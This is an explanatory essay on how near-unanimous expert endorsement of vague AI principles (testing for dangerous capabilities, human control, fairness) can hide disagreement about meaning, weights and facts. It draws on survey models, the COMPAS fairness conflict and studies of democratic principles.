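# What Expert Endorsement of Vague AI Principles Reveals and Hides About Disagreement

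## What an expert endorsement records

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) almost unanimously agree with many general statements about how companies should develop it, such as that outside auditors should examine powerful models or that humans should keep control of AI systems. But they disagree about which laws and practices would put those principles into effect.

Researchers, companies and campaigners report experts' agreement with AI principles as a percentage or a list of names, and offer it to governments as a basis for standards and regulation. How far governments can rely on it depends on what the experts did when they agreed, which requires a few definitions to describe.

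A *principle* is a general statement of what people should do or value that leaves out who must do what, when, or at what cost. An *endorsement* is a survey answer, vote or signature that records a person's assent to a text. An expert who ticks a box beside a sentence has assented to it, but an observer has to infer what the expert believes. A *reading* is one specific meaning that a person can give to a vague sentence. *Specification* means rewriting a principle to settle who does what, when, under which conditions and at what cost.

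Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that nobody can deduce working rules from a principle alone, because facts about the technology and its setting are needed at every step. Wide consensus on a principle therefore does nothing to justify the rules later derived from it. If that is right, an expert can consistently accept a principle and reject every proposed specification of it.

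### Vagueness, ambiguity and underspecification

In everyday speech, a sentence is vague if people can take it in several ways, and the phrase "vague principle" uses the word in that loose sense. Philosophers of language use the word more strictly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes three features that ordinary usage treats as one.

A word is vague in the strict sense if it lacks a sharp boundary, so that in some cases it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Developers should assess powerful models before release" is vague because of "powerful". The largest model of the year is clearly powerful and a spam filter clearly isn't, but competent speakers hesitate over some models in between, and a dictionary definition doesn't settle those cases.

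An ambiguous sentence has two or more distinct meanings. For example, the grammar of "An independent body should audit every frontier model" permits two readings (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its day). One is that a single body, perhaps a national inspectorate, should audit all the models. The other is that each model should have an independent auditor, but different models may have different auditors, such as rival firms. An expert who wants a public inspectorate and an expert who wants a private market in audits can both endorse the sentence.

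A statement is underspecified when its words are clear but it leaves out details. The encyclopedia's example is a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The hearer understands every word but cannot tell where the speaker is going. Similarly, "Developers should pay for outside audits of their models" leaves open when and how often audits should happen, how much developers should pay, and what follows from a bad result.

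Whether a sentence is ambiguous or underspecified affects what an endorsement of it shows. Two people who interpret an ambiguous sentence differently have endorsed different claims, whereas two people who endorse an underspecified sentence have endorsed the same claim and so agree about something, though perhaps very little. Asking the author what the sentence meant will usually resolve an ambiguity. With an underspecified sentence, the author may not have meant anything further, so somebody has to decide what it leaves open, and no endorser has yet approved that decision.

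### What two endorsers can still disagree about

Suppose two experts endorse the sentence "AI developers should test models for dangerous capabilities". This is a shortened form of a statement that 98% of respondents agreed with in a survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*.

Two experts who endorse testing a model for dangerous capabilities may disagree about what that means. One may think of a test as a set of questions that the company's own staff put to the model, while the other has in mind weeks of effort by outside specialists to get harmful help out of it. "Dangerous capabilities" might cover only help with weapons, or also skill at manipulating people. Disagreement over some words is deeper. Mittelstadt counts "fairness" and "dignity" among the essentially contested concepts, whose rival meanings people hold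 sincerely and rationally, depending on their political and philosophical background.

Even if two experts agree that the principle means, for example, six weeks of outside testing for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, they may still disagree about how much it weighs against other aims. One would hold a release back for the full six weeks whatever competitors did, while the other would cut the tests short once a rival was a month from launch. Both believe that developers should test, but "should" doesn't specify how much to give up for testing.

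Two experts who agree on the weights can still disagree about the facts to which the principle applies. One believes next month's model could give real help to an attacker, so the duty applies now. The other believes no model will come near that level for years, so the duty requires nothing for now. Evidence could in principle settle this disagreement, unlike the one about weights.

Experts may also endorse the same principle for different reasons. One expert wants tests because she fears a catastrophe, and another because he expects clean results that will calm the public. Their reasons make no difference when they endorse the principle, but they do after five years of clean results. The expert who wanted to calm the public will then think the tests have served their purpose, while the one who feared a catastrophe will wonder whether the tests are any good.

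Real documents contain something close to this list. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, public bodies and other organisations. Five principles each appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. The organisations differed on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, which issues, domains or actors they concern, and how to put them into practice. It was also unclear which principle should take priority in a conflict. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, but some organisations wanted it to reduce harm, others for legal reasons or to win trust, and a few linked it to democracy. They also wanted developers to disclose different things, ranging from source code to a system's limitations to investments in AI.

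This is limited evidence about experts, because the documents record the positions of organisations. The convergence also depends partly on how the researchers coded the documents. Jobin and colleagues counted "explainability", "communication" and "disclosure" all as transparency, and a broader category includes more documents. The divergences are a more robust finding, because they appear even among documents that the researchers had placed under one heading.

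### Surveys, negotiated documents and letters

Expert endorsements become public through surveys, negotiated documents and open letters. In a survey, researchers write the sentences and each respondent answers them separately. In a negotiated document, participants propose, amend and remove sentences until enough of them will accept what remains, as with the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California. In an open letter, a few people fix the text and everyone else can only choose whether to sign it. An expert who accepts half of the letter and declines to sign is absent from the list of signatures, as is one who never received the letter. The list therefore gives a count of supporters but no rate of agreement, whereas a survey can report how many experts received the question, how many answered and how many agreed.

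Surveys of this kind commonly use an agree/disagree scale, also called a Likert scale. Respondents read a statement and pick one of several answers, often five, from "strongly disagree" through a neutral midpoint to "strongly agree". Schuett and colleagues numbered the five answers from −2 to 2 and added an "I don't know" option. Researchers then report the share of respondents who chose either agreeing answer, the mean of the numbers, or both.

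Two sets of responses can have the same percentage agreement but different means. If 60 of 100 respondents agree strongly, 35 agree somewhat and 5 choose the midpoint, agreement is 95% and the mean is (60 × 2 + 35 × 1) / 100 = 1.55. If only 5 agree strongly, 90 agree somewhat and 5 choose the midpoint, agreement is still 95%, but the mean is 1.0.

Neither number shows whether the respondents agree on what the statement means, what matters most, what the facts are or why they endorse it. A respondent who strongly agrees that developers should test their models can be certain of it and still rank testing below ten other things. "Somewhat agree" is harder to interpret. It may express mild support for the statement, full support for a weak reading of it, or support on a condition that respondents cannot state on the scale.

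### Apparent and substantive agreement

Agreement is *apparent* when people endorse the same words but would disagree once someone specified what the words mean. It is *substantive* when they would still agree after someone stated the meaning, the trade-offs and the application. The recorded endorsements look identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes a second observation. One way is to ask the same people whether they endorse a more specific version, such as "Before releasing a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, the developer must give an outside laboratory six weeks to test it for help with biological weapons, and must postpone the release if the tests are unfinished." If nearly all of them endorse this version too, the agreement was substantive, at least on the points it specifies, but if only half do, the agreement was apparent.

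Support for a specified principle can fall without the endorsers disagreeing with one another. If all of them reject the six weeks because they want twelve, support for the specified sentence drops to zero while they still agree completely. A single specification is therefore a rather weak test of disagreement, and offering several rival ones is better because it shows whether the endorsers split. A concrete case also works. Suppose a developer's own staff tested a model for two days, found nothing and released it, and the endorsers are asked whether the developer did what the principle requires. Since the facts are fixed, opposite verdicts from people who endorsed the same principle point to different readings of it.

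Philosophers have studied a conversational phenomenon closely related to apparent agreement. Naess (2005), in *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, starts with one person who utters a sentence to convey a proposition and another who answers "yes" or "certainly", or just nods. Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, imagines two prime ministers discussing events in a third country. One says that the events demand "a strong signal" and the other agrees, but the first means economic benefits and the second means sanctions. Koch defines a merely verbal agreement as one in which one person asserts a proposition *p*, and the other takes the assertion to be a different proposition *q*, believes *q*, and does not believe *p*. In the strong version, the second person rejects *p*. Apparent agreement is the broader notion because it also covers people who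 understand a sentence in the same way but would disagree about how much to give up for it.

Koch argues that a misunderstanding is harder to detect when people think they agree, because they go ahead and act. People who think they disagree tend to stop and talk, which gives them a fair chance of finding it. Two researchers who agree to "biweekly" meetings, one meaning twice a week and the other every second week, find out when somebody fails to turn up. Koch uses invented cases and doesn't say whether mistaken agreement or mistaken disagreement does more harm overall. The same problem seems plausible for AI principles, though it would probably take longer to surface. Survey respondents and signatories seldom have to carry out together what they endorsed, so a misunderstanding may go unnoticed for years.

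### Disputes that end when a word goes

Experts can also seem to disagree when their views are compatible. The philosopher William James gave the standard example. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing from north of the squirrel to its east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. People who argue about the answer have no disagreement left once they distinguish these two meanings.

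Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in that sentence. To test for this, he bars the suspect word and has the parties look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. The disagreement over the new sentence must be part of the original one and must not itself be about words. If they find such a sentence, the dispute had substance; otherwise, it was probably verbal. For example, people arguing over whether someone is a murderer can still disagree about who held the knife when "murderer" is barred, but people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about without the word "planet".

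Suppose the method is applied to two experts who disagree about whether current AI models have dangerous capabilities. Once they stop using that phrase, it turns out that both believe the models give useful help to a trained chemist but no help that a beginner could turn into a weapon, so they disagreed only about what the phrase meant.

Chalmers gives two cautions that apply to principles. First, some verbal disputes are worth having because the meaning of the word has practical consequences. If a statute imposes duties on developers whose models have "dangerous capabilities", the meaning of that phrase determines which developers have those duties. Second, the method can fail for very basic concepts, because banning the word leaves the parties with no other way to state their disagreement. His leading candidates are moral terms, and "should" may well be one of these concepts. Two experts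 who can't state a disagreement without the word "should" may therefore still disagree.

One recent debate shows both ingredients. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, was written jointly by members of two camps. The *AI 2027* camp expected AI to transform the world within a decade, while the *Normal Technology* camp expected gradual change like that from electricity or the internet. Part of the trouble was that people had used "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean different things. The essay defined it as AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both camps then agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would be anything but normal if it arrived within the next decade. At a two-day workshop that July, participants had looked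 for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none.

The two camps still disagreed, however. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while the other camp expected humans to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years. In Chalmers's terms, the dispute was at most partly verbal. Some of the apparent conflict also had a nonverbal source, since an onlooker could easily mistake the camps' disagreement about the long run for one about the next few years. One of the agreements listed in the essay is that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, but the two camps may interpret that principle differently.

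Banning a word can also test whether people agree. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, suggests asking people to describe what they expect to see without using the term "Artificial Intelligence" or words like "computers" or "think". Their answers may reveal conflicting expectations. For the principle about testing, the banned words would be "test" and "dangerous". An expert who had endorsed the principle would have to write down what the developer's staff should do, to which model, and what result should make them hold the model back.

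## How one sentence gathers agreement from people who read it differently

Suppose a sentence has three readings, and each expert endorses it if she accepts at least one of them. Then at least as many experts endorse the sentence as accept its most popular reading, and more do whenever someone rejects that reading but accepts another.

### A model of assent

Suppose 60% of experts accept each of the three readings, and an expert's view of one reading is independent of her view of the others. She withholds her endorsement only if she rejects all three, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so 93.6% of experts endorse the sentence. Only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% accept all three readings, while 43.2% accept exactly two and 28.8% exactly one. A survey would show near-unanimity even though no reading has more than 60% support.

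If a government then turned one of the readings into law, 64% of the endorsers (60 out of every 93.6) would be content. The rest could fairly complain that they had agreed to something else.

More generally, if a share *p* of experts accepts each of *k* independent readings, endorsement is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% agreed that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities. Three independent readings with 73% support each would produce that figure, as would five with 54% each, or a single shared reading that 98% accepted. Nobody knows how many readings the respondents had in mind, so these examples are not estimates of what they believed.

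Independence is probably too strong an assumption, because experts who worry about AI tend to accept several demanding readings and those who don't tend to reject them. Suppose half the experts are worried and accept each reading with probability 0.9, while the other half accept each with probability 0.3. Each reading still has 60% support overall, but endorsement falls to 82.8%, and the share who accept all three rises to 37.8%. In the extreme case, the same 60% of experts accept every reading, and endorsement is also 60%.

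Correlation can also be negative, for instance when the readings belong to rival political programmes and people who reject one are especially likely to accept another. Endorsement can then reach 100% without any expert accepting all three readings, as when 80% of the experts accept two readings each and 20% accept one.

Some readings of a sentence differ only in strength. "Developers should test their models" may mean some testing, a week of it, or six weeks of it by outsiders, and an expert who accepts the strongest reading will normally accept the weaker ones. The sentence's endorsement rate then equals support for its weakest reading. If 95% of experts support some testing, 60% a week, and 30% six weeks by outsiders, then 95% will endorse the sentence, and a campaigner for six weeks of outside testing can quote that figure even though only 30% support the proposal.

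The model also assumes that experts search for a reading they can accept. An expert with fifty statements to review may instead judge only the first reading that comes to mind. If that reading is random, endorsement is only 60%, although two endorsers may still have judged different readings. A cautious signatory who expects to be held to the words may endorse a statement only if she can accept every reading. The following results assume that an expert has a 60% chance of accepting each reading, independently of the others.

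| An expert endorses the sentence if she accepts | Share who endorse |
|---|---|
| all three readings | 21.6% |
| the first reading that comes to mind | 60% |
| at least one of the first two that come to mind | 84% |
| at least one of the three readings | 93.6% |

The experts' opinions are the same in every row. A real group probably mixes these habits. In ordinary conversation, people usually look for a sensible meaning in what they hear, and this pushes a group towards the last row. Endorsement can also be high among people who consider only one reading, if the most obvious reading is mild.

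### Four readings of human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The announcement, the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), contains material for at least four readings of "humans must remain in control of AI":

- AI systems must do what people want.
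- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to step in.
- AI systems must not build or improve other AI systems without human direction.
- Elected governments must shape the future of AI.

The first two come from one of the four "guardrails" on which Burnham seeks international agreement, the third from a warning about self-improving AI, and the fourth from Burnham's quoted remarks.

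An expert can accept any one of these readings and reject another. Engineers who can halt all their company's models within a second have control on the second reading, even if no elected government has any say in what the company does. A government that licensed a laboratory to leave all its research to AI would satisfy the fourth reading but violate the third. An expert who hopes that automated research will cure diseases sooner might welcome such a licence, as long as somebody can still switch the systems off. Even the first two readings differ, because a system may do what people want for years although nobody could stop it if it no longer did.

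The first reading also splits, depending on who "people" are. A model that refuses to help a user build a weapon goes against that user's wishes but does what nearly everyone else wants. Burnham presumably doesn't mean that AI should obey every user, since another of the guardrails is that AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors.

These four readings are compatible, and Burnham may well intend all of them. A government could demand all four at once, but it would then need experts who accept every one. If each reading independently had 60% support, 97.4% of experts would accept at least one and so endorse the sentence, while 13% would accept all four. These percentages are invented, and real support for the second reading is surely higher than for the fourth.

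### Readings that exclude one another

"AI should be fair" raises a harder problem, because some of its readings cannot all be satisfied at once. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe and used in American criminal justice to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, meaning that black and white defendants with that rating were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were correct, but ProPublica and Northpointe were using different measures of fairness.

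Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with an equation that holds within any group:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who go on to reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk. Chouldechova writes TPR as 1 − FNR, where FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk.

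In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50% and 20%, and a risk tool has a PPV and TPR of 0.8 in each group. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool rates 400 of them high-risk. Since only 80% of its high-risk ratings are correct, it also wrongly rates 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend as high-risk, a false-positive rate of 20%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend, and the tool rates 160 of them high-risk. It also wrongly rates 40 of the 800 people who don't reoffend as high-risk, a false-positive rate of 5%.

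Northpointe's standard, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, requires equal PPV in both groups, and here the tool meets it. ProPublica's standard, error rate balance, requires equal false-positive and false-negative rates. The tool fails it, because a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in the first group as in the second.

Suppose the designers lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5%, which allows 25 mistaken high-risk ratings. If the tool still finds 400 reoffenders, its PPV in that group rises to 94%, and a high-risk rating no longer means the same thing in both groups. If the PPV instead stays at 80%, the tool can make only 100 correct high-risk ratings, so it misses 400 of the 500 reoffenders. A useful tool can meet both standards only if the base rates are equal or if its high-risk ratings are never wrong.

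In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and TPR are equal for both groups, the equation gives a false-positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

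Experts who favour different standards can therefore all endorse "AI should be fair", but no rule will satisfy them all where base rates differ. Even an expert who finds both standards attractive has to choose, because the readings cannot be combined as they could with human control. Official principles tend to leave the choice open. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, includes fairness in its AI principles but, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, does not choose a criterion for it. Whoever selects a measure of compliance may eventually make the choice. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) argue in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* that a different metric for the same principle leads to a different moral outcome.

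### Serious possibilities and democracies

Even experts sometimes read the same sentence differently, though not every ambiguous sentence has this effect. The best-known evidence comes from the American intelligence service, and Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described it in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 the office's board agreed on an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds this meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

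This is one man's recollection of a small group, but it is useful evidence because the board members were specialists who had discussed the sentence together and approved it without noticing that some of them thought an attack likely and others unlikely.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, tries to prevent such misunderstandings by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a probability above 66%, and "very likely" one above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked members of the public what probabilities sentences from a report conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions are, and they varied widely from person to person, partly with ideology and beliefs about climate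 change. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pull towards 50% in 24 countries. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought the answers closer to the definitions.

Those participants were laypeople, and experts may do better with terms from their own field. But if people tend to hear the reading that fits their prior beliefs, endorsement will be high even among those who consider only one reading, because they will usually accept the one that comes to mind.

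Probability words are convenient for research because each reading is a number. Political words have no such scale, but UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, tried to sort out one of them. In 1949 it sent scholars in many countries a long questionnaire about the meaning of "democracy", and in 1951 it published the results as *Democracy in a World of Tensions*. The respondents included communists as well as liberals, and none of them opposed democracy, which the editors thought was probably new in history. But the respondents disagreed about what democracy meant. Roughly, liberals stressed government *by* the people, through elections that a ruling party can lose, while communists stressed government *for* the people, which a single party might claim to provide.

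Arne Naess, who had studied how people can agree on words without agreeing on what they mean, led the early work on this inquiry. He and two colleagues later collected some three hundred definitions of democracy. In *Interpretation and Preciseness* (1953), Naess defined one sentence as more precise than another if every reasonable interpretation of it is also a reasonable interpretation of the other, but not the other way round. "People must be able to switch off any AI system" is, at least roughly, more precise than "humans must remain in control of AI", because it removes some interpretations and adds none.

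Naess also observed that speakers often have no exact interpretation in mind. An endorser may never have distinguished between "control" as obedience and "control" as the power to intervene. The model does not cover such people because it assumes that every endorser has accepted at least one definite reading. They do not yet disagree with one another, but they might once someone draws the distinction.

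### What AI experts and guidelines mean by the same words

For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, New Zealand and France, and asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy. AI ethics frameworks usually treat privacy as an individual's right, but participants described it as something that families and communities hold together. If one person agrees to share a DNA sample, for example, that is enough if privacy is an individual's right, but if privacy is collective, relatives may also need to consent. Participants tied fairness to access, and one remarked that a system people cannot reach is not fair. For them, transparency meant being able to question and trace a decision, and a technical description was often not enough.

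The study shows that experts can hold these readings, but not how common they are. The researchers approached 62 people, and 14 completed an interview. They asked for definitions "based on your cultural context", which encourages answers that differ from the international frameworks. They mostly compared the participants with those frameworks, so the study gives little idea of how often two participants would have disagreed.

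Reviews of published guidelines have larger samples. The usual reference is still the review by Jobin and colleagues, which covered 84 documents and found eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, followed by justice and fairness (68 documents), non-maleficence and responsibility (60 each), and privacy (47). The other six ranged from beneficence, in 41 documents, to solidarity, in 6.

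The rule behind these counts resembles the model's rule for assent. A document counted towards "justice and fairness" if it contained any of more than a dozen ideas, including equality, diversity, freedom from bias, accessibility and redress. If one document called only for a right to redress and another only for unbiased systems, both would be among the 68.

Documents that used the same heading also made different demands. Few of them defined responsibility. Some assigned it to developers, others to designers, institutions or the industry, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is. For transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. Some demands conflicted, as larger and more diverse datasets might reduce bias but are hard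 to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

Later reviews confirm the convergence on a few words. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and grouped their contents under 17 principles. Transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability were again among the most common. Some recent works mention the convergence without adding new evidence for it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, cites the 84-document review.

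Reviewers agree less about which principles form the core. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared the core lists in four reviews and found that only justice and fairness appeared in all of them. They then examined 40 guidelines. Freedom appeared in 71% of those from public bodies, 64% of those from expert groups and none of those from companies. It appeared in 47.5% overall, so a reviewer who required a majority would have left it out. Lee (2026), in *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, drew 17 principles from 37 earlier studies and found no consensus among those studies on which should come first.

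Most of the later evidence that shared principles mean different things in different documents consists of examples. Corrêa and colleagues repeat one from a 2020 review by Fjeld and colleagues, in which two documents both count as supporting privacy. A 2018 Chinese white paper allowed for AI to gather more information about people than they had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper called for the public to learn enough about data collection to consent effectively.

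In *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, Guy, Cox and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier reviews overstated the consensus. They collected 80 statements, current in May 2024, from 66 organisations with influence in the United Kingdom. They kept the organisations' own terms where they could and arrived at 31 principles. Transparency was again the most common, but it appeared in only 76% of the statements. They attribute part of the earlier agreement to reviewers grouping different terms under one heading, which is a common practice. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes a review that reduced 54 ethical terms to eight principles.

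Grouping related principles mechanically raises the counts, just as splitting them lowers the counts. Guy and colleagues count explainability and interpretability separately from transparency, whereas Jobin and colleagues grouped all three. But the number of categories doesn't explain everything. Rudschies and colleagues distinguished 49 principles, more than any other study discussed here, and still found transparency in 97.5% of their documents, perhaps because they also counted principles that a text mentioned only implicitly. Coding also depends on judgment. When a third researcher recoded 13 of the 80 statements for Guy and colleagues, the results matched the original coding 73% of the time.

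Guy and colleagues also argue that words such as "risk", "fairness" and "responsibility" have so little specific meaning that organisations can define them to suit themselves. They call the result "a consensus of terms without any real conceptual consensus". Mittelstadt had already warned that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. Mittelstadt's claim doesn't follow from theirs and needs different evidence.

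Guy and colleagues counted which terms appear in the statements but did not systematically compare what each organisation meant by "fairness". They present the point about self-serving definitions as speculation. The close reading by Jobin and colleagues and the contrast between the Chinese and Indian documents are better evidence for it.

Raphael Max also argues that people often mistake agreement on labels for agreement on content, and proposes a test that does not depend on how a reviewer groups the terms: a moral concept is useful for criticism only if it specifies what would satisfy it and what would fail it, and addresses the trade-offs. "False-positive rates must be equal across groups" passes the first part because anyone with the data can check it. It passes the second only if its supporters also say how much predictive parity they would give up.

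## What happens to agreement when a principle is made specific

If people interpret a principle differently, or endorse it without weighing it against anything else they want, some of them should withdraw their support once somebody applies it to a specific case. Political scientists tested this with democratic principles long before anyone surveyed AI experts, and found that support fell steeply.

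### Voters in two American cities

In the 1950s, political theorists commonly held that democracy needs nearly everyone to agree on its fundamentals. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, set out to see whether Americans did agree. They drew a random 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, and asked them about five abstract statements:

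- Democracy is the best form of government.
- Voters should choose public officials by majority vote.
- Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy.
- The minority should be free to criticise majority decisions.
- People in the minority should be free to try to win majority support.

Between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters agreed with each principle. The interviewers also asked about ten statements that applied these principles to particular people and events, and Prothro and Grigg worked out which answer to each statement followed from the principles. In the table, a city counts as divided if between 25% and 75% of its voters gave that answer, which is closer to an even split than to unanimity.

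| Statement (shortened) | Answer that follows | Divided | Majority gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | Both cities | Tallahassee |
| Only taxpayers should vote on tax-supported projects | Disagree | Neither | Both cities |
| White people should keep a legally elected black mayor out of office | Disagree | Tallahassee | Neither |
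| People should keep a legally elected Communist mayor out of office | Disagree | Both cities | Both cities |
| A medical association may get doctors to vote as a bloc | Agree | Both cities | Both cities |
| A person may make a speech against churches and religion | Agree | Both cities | Neither |
| A person may make a speech for government ownership of big industries | Agree | Neither | Neither |
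| A Communist may make a speech for Communism | Agree | Both cities | Tallahassee |
| A black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Tallahassee | Neither |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Both cities | Both cities |

None of the ten statements reached 90% agreement in either city. Both were university towns, and Prothro and Grigg expected the many educated voters there to make consensus more likely.

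The study includes one full derivation, which starts from the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. People who pay no tax are citizens, and a decision on a tax-supported project is government policy, so people who pay no tax should have a vote on it. Most voters in both cities rejected this conclusion, including 75.8% of highly educated voters in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee. Many must have contradicted themselves. For example, if 95% of a group endorse a principle and 60% reject something that follows from it, at least 55% have done both.

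### Did the cases follow from the principles?

Prothro and Grigg thought it virtually self-evident that the cases follow logically from the principles, though they expected critics to disagree. They granted that restricting a vote to taxpayers might be good policy, but said it is inconsistent with a principle that allows no exceptions.

This seems right for the taxpayers' referendum but less so for the doctors. A voter who wants all citizens to have equal influence might object to an association organising doctors to gain more influence, yet Prothro and Grigg counted that objection as undemocratic. Similarly, a voter who would keep an elected Communist out of office may fear there would be no more elections.

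Prothro and Grigg also conceded that differences in how people interpreted the questions had "undoubtedly influenced the results". They concluded from a pilot test that the wordings had a common meaning but evoked different attitudes. Someone who would silence a Communist was probably expressing hostility to Communism, since nearly everyone endorsed free speech in general. The researchers added that the answers varied systematically with education and region, which random misunderstanding would not produce.

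That reply deals with careless reading, but the groups may still have had different principles in mind from the start. A voter may have read "every citizen" as "every citizen with a stake in the matter" and so never contradicted himself. The study shows that agreement on the wording did not extend to specific cases, but it does not show whether this was because people read the principles differently or because they had different priorities.

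The format of the questions probably exaggerated the fall. The democratic answer was "agree" for all five abstract statements but "disagree" for six of the ten specific ones. People who tend to agree with any statement would therefore give democratic answers to the abstract statements and undemocratic answers to many of the specific ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because "agree" was the democratic answer to three of the six statements that divided both cities. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, also called the questionnaire carelessly constructed and tied to a narrow conception of democracy.

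People's answers about specific cases also don't necessarily reveal what they will do. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of respondents said that a black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a black candidate had campaigned a few months earlier, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him.

Agreement also falls in other surveys when a principle is made specific. In 1938, according to Gallup's *Tolerance of Free Speech Had Its Limits*, 96% of Americans said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 40% would let radicals hold meetings and express their views, and 36% would let communists do so. Supporting free speech meant answering "yes" to all three questions, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain the difference. A commentary in TribLive describes a similar result from a 2021 survey in 33 countries. People everywhere supported free speech in the abstract, but fewer supported speech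 that offended minority groups or religious beliefs.

### Whether knowledge closes the gap

AI experts know far more about AI than most voters know about democratic theory, so they may apply their principles more consistently. Prothro and Grigg's data offer some support for this. On every specific statement, highly educated voters gave the democratic answer more often than voters with less education, and the difference remained after allowing for income and city. But even among the highly educated, at least 90% gave the democratic answer on only three of the ten statements in Ann Arbor and on none in Tallahassee.

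McClosky's *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964) compared usable questionnaires from 3,020 political leaders and 1,484 members of the public. The leaders were delegates and alternates to the 1956 party conventions, and ranged from precinct workers to senators. According to Femia's summary, support for democratic ideals tended to erode in concrete cases, and leaders affirmed the ideals more enthusiastically than ordinary citizens did.

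In an early report to respondents, the Laboratory for Research in Social Relations (1960) at the University of Minnesota gave average scores for belief in equal legal rights and protections on a scale from 0 to 9. Democratic leaders averaged 6.95 and Republican leaders 6.26, while the followers of both parties averaged about 5.3. On policy, however, the leaders were much further apart than their followers. For example, 66.2% of Democratic leaders and 22.3% of Republican leaders wanted more federal aid to education, compared with 74.9% of Democratic followers and 64.8% of Republican followers.

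These figures show that well-informed people can agree with each other more than the public does about a principle, but less about what the government should do. The same could easily be true of AI experts, who have had more time than most people to form opinions about particular measures. The figures don't show leaders contradicting themselves, because federal aid to education is not an application of equal legal rights.

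### Why support for the means lags behind

The best-known case of people endorsing a goal but rejecting the means comes from research on racial attitudes in the United States. In the mid-1960s, roughly two-thirds of white Americans told interviewers that black and white children should attend the same schools. By the mid-1980s, more than nine in ten did. Over the same period, the share who wanted the federal government to integrate schools fell from around four in ten to around a quarter. Researchers call the difference the principle–implementation gap. Observers still saw a conflict despite near-unanimity on the principle. Bobo, in *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century*, quotes the political scientist Andrew Hacker, who wrote in 1992 that "a huge racial chasm remains".

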